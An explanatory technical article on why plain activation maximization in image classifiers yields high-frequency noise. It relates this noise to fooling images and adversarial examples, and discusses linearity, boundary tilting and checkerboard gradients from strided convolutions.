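# Why unregularized activation maximization yields adversarial noise

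## Searching for the image that most excites a unit

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an arbitrary image, and gradually changes the pixels to strengthen the part's response. The final image is meant to show what the part detects, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a face. On most image networks, the plain version of the method instead produces fine-grained static that triggers a strong response but that people cannot interpret. Researchers only partly understand why.

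A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The whole list can be treated as one point, x, in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Increasing the red value of one pixel moves the point along one axis.

A unit is whatever the researcher chooses to maximize. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one neuron's filter applied at every position in the image), a direction in a layer's activations, or a classifier's score for a class such as "bell pepper". In each case, the network turns the image x into one number, a(x), the unit's activation.

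A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the raw score because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. They got worse images when they maximized the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, did too, but they note that the conversion to probabilities may simply make the optimization harder.

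### The algorithm

The search has to know which way to change the pixels, and the input gradient supplies that. Written ∇a(x), it is another list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation rises when that value goes up and all the others stay put. Backpropagation, the same procedure that researchers use to train networks, computes the whole list in one pass backward through the layers. In training, the images are fixed and the network's weights change; here it is the other way round. For a small change δ to the image,

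a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + ∇a(x) · δ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along the gradient makes this sum largest. So the search takes a small step that way, computes the gradient afresh at the new image, and steps again:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

The search usually starts from random noise, though some researchers start from plain grey or zeros. Nobody has a principled value for the step size η, so researchers find one by trial. A step can push pixels outside their valid range, which is 0 to 1 after rescaling, so clipping resets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The search ends when the activation reaches a chosen level, when it stops rising, or after a fixed number of steps.

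The update rule has no term for how much the image resembles a photograph. A step that turns static into slightly different static counts as much as one that draws a petal if both raise the activation by the same amount.

### What researchers wanted from it

In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. A similar experiment on a network is to run a large photo collection through it and find the pictures that excite a unit most. But if a photo of a bird on a branch excites the unit, we can't tell from the photo alone whether the bird or the branch was responsible, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. An image built from the unit's gradient should contain only things that raise the activation.

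Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), and their pictures were readable. They used networks trained without labels on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Each search started from uniform random pixels and ran until the activation had nearly stopped rising. From nine different random starts, most searches arrived at roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units yielded shapes like half-formed digits, and others yielded corners.

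Erhan and colleagues constrained the search by rescaling the image after every step to the average norm (the length of the image as a vector of pixel values) of the images in the dataset. They also tried keeping the pixel values of the digit images between 0 and 1, but this made the results worse. When they moved to larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single image. They attributed this to the greater complexity of the larger patches. Size alone cannot fully explain the failure, since the digit images had nearly twice as many pixels as these patches.

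Simonyan and colleagues then applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes. For a class c with score S_c, they maximized S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where the second term penalizes extreme pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from an all-zero image and added the average training image at the end. People could recognize aspects of the class in the resulting images, often several in one image.

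### What comes out without constraints

Nguyen and colleagues removed the penalty as well. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output in CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. The final image strongly excites that output, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency speckle.

Olah and colleagues report that activation maximization on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, still produces noise when the step size is carefully tuned. They add that a long enough search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. The gradient therefore contains useful signal, but something else overwhelms it.

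The noise gives researchers almost no help in learning what the unit does when the network handles real pictures, because such speckle never occurs in them. It does show that the network can confidently label an image "bell pepper" when no pepper is visible, which worried people concerned with security.

### Frequency, priors and small changes

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness changes across an image. If brightness rises from black to white and falls back once across a row of 224 pixels, the frequency is one cycle per image width. If the pixels alternate between black and white, the row has 112 cycles, which is the highest frequency it can represent.

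The Fourier transform splits any image into waves of this kind, and the power at a frequency is the squared strength of its wave. In natural images the power falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency f cuts the power to a quarter. A wave at 112 cycles has about 1/12,500 of the power of a wave at one cycle. This pattern has been in the literature since 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). The average power spectrum of the 12,000 patches analysed in *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) fits it well, with a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. Single photographs vary around that slope.

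In static, every pixel takes an independent random value, so all waves have the same power on average. There are many more distinct waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so of the waves up to 112 cycles, those above 56 carry about three quarters of the power, compared with about one seventh in a 1/f² image. A search that starts from random noise therefore starts with a spectrum very different from a photograph's.

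A prior is any constraint or preference that pushes the searched image toward natural images. Most priors are added as a penalty R(x), so the search maximizes a(x) − R(x). The λ‖x‖² term above is a weak prior. Others penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step. With priors like these, the bell pepper search produces recognizable parts of a pepper, though they are often scattered across the image instead of forming one whole pepper.

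Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the trade-off an exact form. Let p(x) be the probability of x as a natural image. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a required average activation, and the solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β a(x))

where β grows with the activation required. The single most probable image under q is the one that maximizes log p(x) + β a(x). At β = 0 the unit plays no part and q is just the distribution of natural images. As β grows, the log p(x) term counts for less and less, and dropping it altogether leaves plain activation maximization.

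Natural images fill only a tiny part of the 150,528-dimensional space, since almost any random choice of pixel values looks like static. Researchers picture photographs as lying approximately on a data manifold, a thin curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Adding static to a photo moves it off the manifold, while turning the photographed object slightly moves it along the surface.

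An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network's answer changes but a person's does not. The standard illustration is an altered photo that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". Finding one also means following a gradient, but the search starts from a real photo x and must stay close to it. In the usual formulation, as in *FPT-Noise* (2025), the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the network's error on x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and pulls δ back inside that limit after each gradient step.

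The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image shift by up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels, which is hard to notice. If all 150,528 values shift that far, the L2 norm of the change is about 12. An L2 budget of 12 would also allow an attacker to turn about fifty pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

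Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that the trainer keeps generating against it, so that it learns to give the right answer on them too.

### The noise in current work

The problem persists in newer networks. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) worked with three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They describe high-frequency artifacts as the usual result of optimizing pixels directly, so they searched over Fourier waves instead. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) also reports these artifacts, along with a lack of any consistent global structure.

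The unit can also be a direction in a network's activations, rather than a neuron or a class. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept vectors, which are directions that a simple classifier has learned to associate with a concept such as "car". They found that a naive search for an image whose activations line up with such a vector often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

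Noise left over from the starting image does not fully explain why the results are uninterpretable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from a plain grey image with added noise of at most 8/255 per value and runs 500 steps within an L2 radius of 100. On a 224 × 224 input, that radius allows a typical change of about a quarter of the full brightness range at every value, far more than the starting noise. The images are still uninterpretable when the encoder has had no adversarial training.

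The most detailed recent evidence comes from image generators. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step from a compressed version of the image. They optimized this compressed version rather than the pixels. Some searches targeted a raw channel, and others targeted a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into more specific parts. Unless they started from an image that already leaned toward the target, both kinds of search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel they tried while tuning the method. Even with such a starting image, searches on raw channels sometimes failed. One channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, but its pictures mixed scraps of fur, eyes and paws from no particular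 animal.

The noise can also return in a search that has priors. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts human brain activity from video, and searched for the still image with the highest predicted response in a brain region that prefers faces. They limited the image to coarse waves and penalized its total power. In greyscale, the result had face-like features and a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Allowing colour tripled the number of values the search could adjust. The response rose only to 0.343, but a high-frequency texture now appeared over the face.

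*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) overstates the case when it calls unnatural images the inevitable result of unconstrained optimization. The 2009 pictures were readable even though only their norm was fixed, and adversarially trained networks give recognizable pictures under much the same plain search.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the noise. It may come from the same weakness that adversarial examples exploit. Strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink an image as it passes through the network, may add grid patterns to the gradient. Natural images may vary little along many directions in pixel space, so training barely constrains the network's response along them. The network may also have learned patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Part of the problem may be how the search moves through pixel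 space, which researchers can test by changing the search while keeping the network fixed. They can also test the network's role by running the same search on an adversarially trained network.

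## How fooling images relate to adversarial examples

The static that activation maximization produces resembles the perturbations that turn a photo into an adversarial example, and nearly the same computation produces both. Let S_t(x) be a classifier's raw score for a class t. An attacker who wants the network to assign a photo x₀ to class t solves this problem:

maximize S_t(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

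Activation maximization on the same unit drops the photo and the limit:

maximize S_t(x)

Both searches step along ∇S_t. They differ only in the starting image and in the budget, which the attack enforces after every step.

An adversarial attack becomes activation maximization if it starts from noise and has an L∞ budget of 1, because every pixel value may then move anywhere in its valid range and the limit never takes effect. Some published searches fall between the two. In the search by Simonyan and colleagues, x = 0 stood for the average training image, so their penalty λ‖x‖² grew with the squared distance from that image. In effect, they attacked the average image with a soft limit instead of a hard one.

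Attackers usually maximize the logarithm of the class probability p_t, not the raw score, which changes the gradient a little. Since log p_t = S_t − log Σ_c exp(S_c), its gradient is

∇log p_t = ∇S_t − Σ_c p_c ∇S_c

The second term lowers the scores of the classes currently competing with t. As p_t approaches 1, this term cancels the first and the gradient approaches zero. A search that maximizes the probability therefore slows down once the network is confident, while a search that maximizes the raw score can continue.

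Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed a target label and looked for the smallest change to an image that produced it. Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimized the network's error on the target label plus a penalty on the size of the change. They found a nearly invisible change for every network and image they tried. On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

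Random noise the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The digits became hardly readable, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and the gradient supplies that direction.

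### Fooling images

An adversarial example still contains the photo it was made from. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, an earlier paper by the team behind the bell pepper search, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether networks also give confident labels to images with no recognizable content. They had hoped their searches would produce recognizable pictures, but most did not, and they called the results fooling images.

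They used LeNet, a small convolutional network that misread 0.94% of MNIST test digits, and a version of AlexNet whose first guess was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photos. Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. For every class, the algorithm stores the image that has scored the highest confidence so far. In each round it copies one stored image at random, mutates the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces that image.

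An image's encoding limits how the algorithm can mutate it. In the direct encoding, each pixel value was a separate number that started out random and mutated independently. The indirect encoding was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One mutation of a CPPN can change the whole image, and the functions inside it tend to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already bred recognizable pictures with CPPNs by picking the images they liked on a website, so this encoding could produce such pictures.

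The third method was gradient ascent on the class probability. It started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise, with a standard deviation of one brightness level, and ran until the confidence reached 99.99%.

| Search | LeNet, MNIST digits | AlexNet, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | median confidence 99.99% after 200 generations | median 21.59% after 20,000 generations; 45 classes reached 99% |
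| Evolution, CPPN encoding | median 99.99% after 200 generations | median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
| Gradient ascent | not tried | 99.99% on the 20 classes shown |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on validation photos that it classified correctly was 86.7%.

The directly encoded images looked like static. The CPPN images had regular patterns, some obviously related to the class. Images that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and an image that AlexNet labelled "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many patterns repeated across the image, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The gradient ascent images were mostly unrecognizable. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the pixel values slightly toward the average at every step and blurred the image, some pictures became clearer, but with the strongest blurring many classes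 never reached 99% confidence.

The experiment with directly encoded evolution shows that static is enough to make LeNet nearly certain of a digit, and that finding such images does not require the backward pass, which evolution never uses. It does not show that LeNet's digit units respond best to static, because evolution started from static and never had to remove it. On ImageNet, evolution failed to find a confident image for most classes in 20,000 generations, while gradient ascent quickly passed 99.99% confidence.

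Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach networks to reject fooling images by training on the CPPN images. For MNIST, they put 6,000 of these images in a new eleventh class and retrained the network. They then evolved new fooling images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of them to the training set, and retrained again, repeating this until they had trained fifteen networks in all. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Evolution still produced images that fooled every network. The median confidence for the new images fluctuated between 72.5% and 99.97% across the retrained networks and was 99.15% for the last one.

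Retraining worked better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The authors suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photos than from handwritten digits. As evidence, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. So it had learned the general look of CPPN images, which might not protect it against gradient ascent, because gradient ascent produces images that look different.

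*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen et al., 2015) mainly hypothesizes that fooling images exist because a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another, so it can assign a class a far larger region of image space than that class's photos occupy. An adversarial example lies just across the border between two regions, while a fooling image lies deep inside one, far from any photo.

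### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of image space, scattered densely enough that one lies near every photo. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which also covers fooling images. It starts from the simplest possible unit, one that multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, a(x) = w · x. Changing the image by η changes the activation by

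w · η = Σ_i w_i η_i

Under an L∞ budget of ε, no term in the sum can exceed ε|w_i|. Every term reaches that bound if the pixel value goes up by ε wherever the weight is positive and down by ε wherever it is negative, which is the change η = ε sign(w). The total gain is

ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

With n weights of average size m, this comes to εmn.

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. If every weight has the same size m and each value moves by a single brightness level (ε = 1/255), the gain is 150,528 × m/255, or about 590m. Changing one value from black to white gains at most m, so this invisible change has the same effect as completely flipping about 590 values.

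If the signs are chosen at random instead, each term is equally likely to be +m/255 or −m/255, and the terms mostly cancel. The expected sum is zero and its typical size is m√n/255, about 1.5m. The two changes to the image are the same size, but the first moves the activation about 390 times as far as the random one. This fits the MNIST result, where heavy random noise did less damage than a faint adversarial change.

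Gradient ascent adds a multiple of the weight vector w, not of sign(w). The two directions are identical when all the weights have the same magnitude. Otherwise, a step along sign(w) increases the activation more under an L∞ limit.

For a real network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the network's error and changed each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which they call the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network (each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs) misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size. The success of such a crude method is their main evidence that networks respond to small changes in a largely linear way.

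Two further experiments connect the argument to fooling images. The first moved an image of a 4 along its gradient sign direction, well past the point where the label changed. The network's ten class scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The image stayed misclassified over a wide range of step sizes, and the scores became extreme as it degenerated into rubbish. On this network, then, an attack that continues past its perturbation limit produces a fooling image, rather than leaving a narrow adversarial region and returning to the correct label.

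In the second experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear classifier made this mistake on 59.8% of the samples. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular stored points, never made it. These results are what we would expect if linear behaviour is responsible. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values fell outside the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. A linear unit's response grows with the size of its input, and a search confined to valid images can't use out-of-range values to increase that response.

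They also tried to make a network assign noise images to a chosen class, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. They drew a noise image and added one step along the gradient of the class probability, which is activation maximization with a single step. Averaged over the ten classes, 75.3% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% for airplanes. They conclude that evolution was more than was needed, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the regular patterns in the CPPN images came from the encoding.

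Training a maxout network against Gaussian noise did not fix the problem either. The network stopped giving any confident labels to the noise, but one gradient sign step on the same noise still fooled it.

### How the gain grows with image size

The formula εmn suggests that the problem gets worse in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that m is not constant. Before training, people set a network's weights at random, and they make the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals neither explode nor die out from layer to layer. The standard choice makes the variance of the weights proportional to 1/n, so their typical size shrinks like 1/√n. The gain then grows like

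ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

With m = 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, the gain of 590m in the example is about 1.5. For a 28 × 28 grey image, which has 784 inputs, the gain is 0.11. The colour image has 192 times as many inputs and about 14 times the gain. The scaling is chosen to keep the activation on an ordinary image about the same size in both cases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n law holds, on average, for untrained deep networks with rectified linear units, whether fully connected or convolutional. These units pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers and are used in many current networks.

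Training could remove the effect, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photos from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. For each size they trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. The networks were equally accurate at every size, but the sum of the absolute gradient entries (‖w‖₁ in the linear argument) still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability to small attacks grew with it. Adversarial training slowed this growth and could nearly eliminate it, but accuracy began to fall at that point.

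They also found that the gradients were much larger on held-out test photos than on the training photos, and that this gap widened during training. They suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients may revert toward their values before training. They did not examine inputs as unusual as random noise, but if the gradients already revert on ordinary unseen photos, they may well do so on the random images where activation maximization starts.

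In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute that dimension matters at all. The activation w · x is also a sum of n terms. They argue that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, w · x grows as fast as w · η, so the change stays the same size relative to the activation. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples, to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Getting 99% of the test digits wrong took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The perturbations looked equally strong to a person, although the large images had more than fifty times as many inputs.

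Both teams enlarged small images without adding much new information, but they got opposite results, probably because their models had different kinds of weights. The linear classifier learns a smooth template of the difference between a 3 and a 7, so the terms w_i x_i tend to add up instead of cancelling, and the activation grows in proportion to n. Random weights have no relation to the image, so most of their terms cancel and the activation grows only like √n times the weight size, while the adversarial gain still grows like n times the weight size. Measurements by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that deep networks still behave like the random case in this respect after training. On this account, high dimension makes a model vulnerable only when its weights do not line up with the images.

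### What linearity does not explain

A real network is linear only locally. With rectified linear units, its output is exactly linear within each small region of image space, but the gradient changes at the region's border. An attack with a budget of 8/255 may cross few enough borders for the linear approximation to hold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, the average size of the gradient almost entirely determined how vulnerable a network was. Activation maximization changes the image much more, so multiplying the initial gradient by the distance doesn't predict the final activation. It can still succeed without global linearity because it recomputes the gradient at every step, and it only needs many pixel values to keep contributing a little each time.

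A more serious gap is that the linear argument explains the strong responses to faint, meaningless-looking patterns but not why those patterns are fine-grained. The gain ε‖w‖₁ does not depend on how the weights are arranged, so shuffling them across the pixels would leave it unchanged. The gradient of a strictly linear unit is w everywhere, so a search that starts from grey repeatedly adds w and produces a picture of w, which would be smooth if the weights were smooth.

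Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated adversarial examples with a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, and wrote that people could not readily recognize its adversarial perturbation as related to either digit. Tanay and Griffin disagree, showing that the perturbation varies slowly across the image and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet on ImageNet photos is high-frequency and means nothing to a person. Both cases involve linear behaviour, so linearity cannot be what makes the GoogLeNet perturbation noisy.

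In an untrained network, the input gradient looks like static under the assumptions that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make about random weights, because its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They found that after training, the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient stayed proportional to each other across their networks, as expected from such entries. This doesn't establish that the trained gradients also look like static, because rearranging the entries leaves both norms unchanged, so a smooth gradient could produce the same result.

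### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offer an explanation that does address the pattern. Their first example is a classification problem where the linear argument is misleading. Images of 100 × 100 pixels have random noise in the left half, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. If these weights have size m, changing every pixel by one brightness level can shift the score by 5,000m/255, about 20m, as the linear argument predicts. But the scores of the two classes are 5,000m apart, so this shift covers only 0.4% of the distance. To reach the boundary between the classes, the right half has to turn mid-grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between them. So this classifier does not suffer from adversarial examples, even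 though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

The trouble starts when the classifier's weights lean toward a direction along which the data hardly vary. Call the direction that separates the classes y and a direction of very low variance z, both of length one and at right angles to each other. Tilting the classifier by an angle θ gives it the weights

c = cos θ · y + sin θ · z

An image that lies one unit from the untilted boundary along y and has almost no component along z has a score of about cos θ. Because c has length one, the score is also the image's distance to the boundary. This distance falls from 0.99 at a tilt of 9 degrees to 0.16 at 81 degrees, so an attacker needs only about a sixth of the change to reach the boundary. The score is still positive, so the label is still right. If the variance along z is a millionth of the variance along y, and both are Gaussian, Tanay and Griffin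 calculate that tilting the classifier from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images. Test accuracy would therefore barely change.

At 81 degrees, the shortest route to the boundary and the gradient both run almost entirely along z. Starting from grey, activation maximization on this classifier would produce an image that is nearly pure z, a pattern the data almost never contain. In photos, the highest spatial frequencies have the least power, which is a reason to expect such an image to look like fine static.

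Tanay and Griffin produced this effect with linear classifiers. In the half-image problem, they replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below an error rate of 2.5%. With regularization, which here means letting the classifier misclassify some training images in return for a wider margin, the weights hardly changed. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the corrupted ones, and its weights ended up nearly perpendicular to the direction between the two class averages. Its adversarial perturbations became barely perceptible, high-frequency and meaningless, like those of GoogLeNet.

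They then trained classifiers on the 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularization. With strong regularization, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As regularization weakened, the weights shifted first toward other smooth patterns and then toward static. The static appeared when training error approached zero and test error had begun to rise, at which point directions of low variance dominated the weights.

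Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes a non-linear version of the same tilting in deep networks, but all of their experiments are on linear classifiers. Their remedy, regularization, does not carry over easily either. The usual form prevented the tilt when the classifier worked directly on pixel values but failed when they rescaled the inputs first, and they say that they do not know how to regularize a deep network effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

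Overfitting is the weaker half of the proposal. If a network's boundary is tilted because it has fit quirks of its training set, its adversarial examples should not fool a network trained on other data. Szegedy and colleagues had already tested this by training separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training set, 30,000 images each. Perturbations made for the first network, then enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused the second to misclassify 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At their original standard deviation of about 0.06, they caused only 5.9% errors, compared with 2.4% for noise.

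Some fooling images also transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, and about 64% of the images evolved for one got the same label from the other. Both copies were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share of matching labels fell to about 20%.

Some of the directions that raise a unit's activation are specific to one network, and others are shared by networks that were trained on different data or have different architectures. Overfitting could produce the network-specific ones. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the shared ones to networks learning similar, roughly linear functions from the same task. The shared directions might also be non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label although people cannot see them. In that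 case, a boundary could tilt toward a low-variance direction without overfitting, because doing so improves accuracy on new photos.

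## How strided convolution and pooling put checkerboards in the gradient

Tanay and Griffin got static from linear classifiers, which have no layers at all. A convolutional network has another possible source of fine patterns: the layers that shrink the image on its way through the network. They matter because of how the search builds its picture. Write g_t for the input gradient at step t. Leaving clipping aside, the image after T steps is

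x_T = x_0 + η(g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{T−1})

The final image is the starting image plus a scaled sum of gradients. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the final image can contain a wave only if the starting image or some gradient contained it. A wave that appears in every gradient at the same position and with the same sign grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while one whose sign flips at random from step to step grows only like √T. A grid that the architecture ties to fixed pixels would therefore build up steadily, whichever unit the search is maximizing.

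### Backward through one strided convolution

A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, over its input and outputs a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the distance between positions. With a stride of 2, the output has half as many values per side as the input. Many networks shrink images this way.

Take a kernel with three weights k₁, k₂ and k₃, and a row of five inputs v₁ to v₅. With stride 2 there are two outputs:

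z₁ = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k₃v₃

z₂ = k₁v₃ + k₂v₄ + k₃v₅

Both outputs use v₃, but only one uses v₂ and only one uses v₄. Suppose the backward pass has already computed how fast the unit's activation rises with each output, and call these rates u₁ and u₂. By the chain rule, the rates for the five inputs are

k₁u₁,  k₂u₁,  k₃u₁ + k₁u₂,  k₂u₂,  k₃u₂

Lecture slides by Batra give the same five terms as an example of a transposed convolution, which many image generators use to enlarge a small map. Each value in the small map adds a copy of the kernel, scaled by that value, to the larger map, and the copies sum where they overlap. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, state the general rule that applying a transposed convolution with the same kernel and stride to the gradient at a strided convolution's output gives the gradient at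 its input.

This operation also produces checkerboards in the output of image generators. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced them to uneven overlap, which occurs whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size. With a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, positions in a long row alternately receive one and two contributions. In an image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the four positions in each 2 × 2 block receive 1, 2, 2 and 4 contributions. If all the weights and incoming gradients are equal, a quarter of the pixels get four times the gradient of another quarter, whatever the image shows.

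| Kernel width | Stride | Contributions per position in a row | Contributions per position in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2, 2 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 for a quarter of positions, 0 for the rest |
| 11 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 4, 6 or 9 |

The last row is the first layer of AlexNet, the network behind the bell pepper image. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used ImageNet classifiers, both contain the kind of layer in the row above. Three quarters of that layer's input positions have no influence on its output, so they get no gradient from it. In a ResNet the layer sits on a shortcut, and gradient still reaches those positions through the main path.

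The gradient can be uneven even when every pixel contributes to the output the same number of times. In a small example from the same group, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), a 2 × 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 slides over a 16 × 16 image of ones with stride 2. Each pixel contributes to the summed output exactly once, through one of the four weights, so the gradient of that sum is +1 at three quarters of the pixels and −1 at the rest, in a regular grid. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, and its gradient would be their sum, 2.

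So the total weight at each position has to match, not just the number of contributions. In one dimension with a stride of 2, a flat incoming gradient stays flat only if the kernel's odd-numbered weights have the same sum as its even-numbered ones. The kernel (1, 2, 1) meets this condition, but (1, 1, 1) does not. In two dimensions, Kinoshita and Kiya require the kernel to equal some smaller kernel convolved with a block of ones as wide as the stride. They think trained kernels will not meet this condition exactly in practice. Odena and colleagues found that image generators with even overlap often learned kernels that still produced checkerboards, though milder ones.

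### The same effect as frequencies

A transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after every value and then convolving as usual. The zeros turn a flat row 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a flat row of ½ plus an alternation between +½ and −½. Half of the signal has moved to the highest frequency the row can represent.

The convolution can then remove the alternation or leave it in, depending on the kernel. The kernel (1, 1, 1) multiplies the flat part by 3 and the alternation by 1, which gives 1.5 ± 0.5, the alternating 1s and 2s from the counting argument. The kernel (1, 2, 1) removes the alternation because it multiplies it by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

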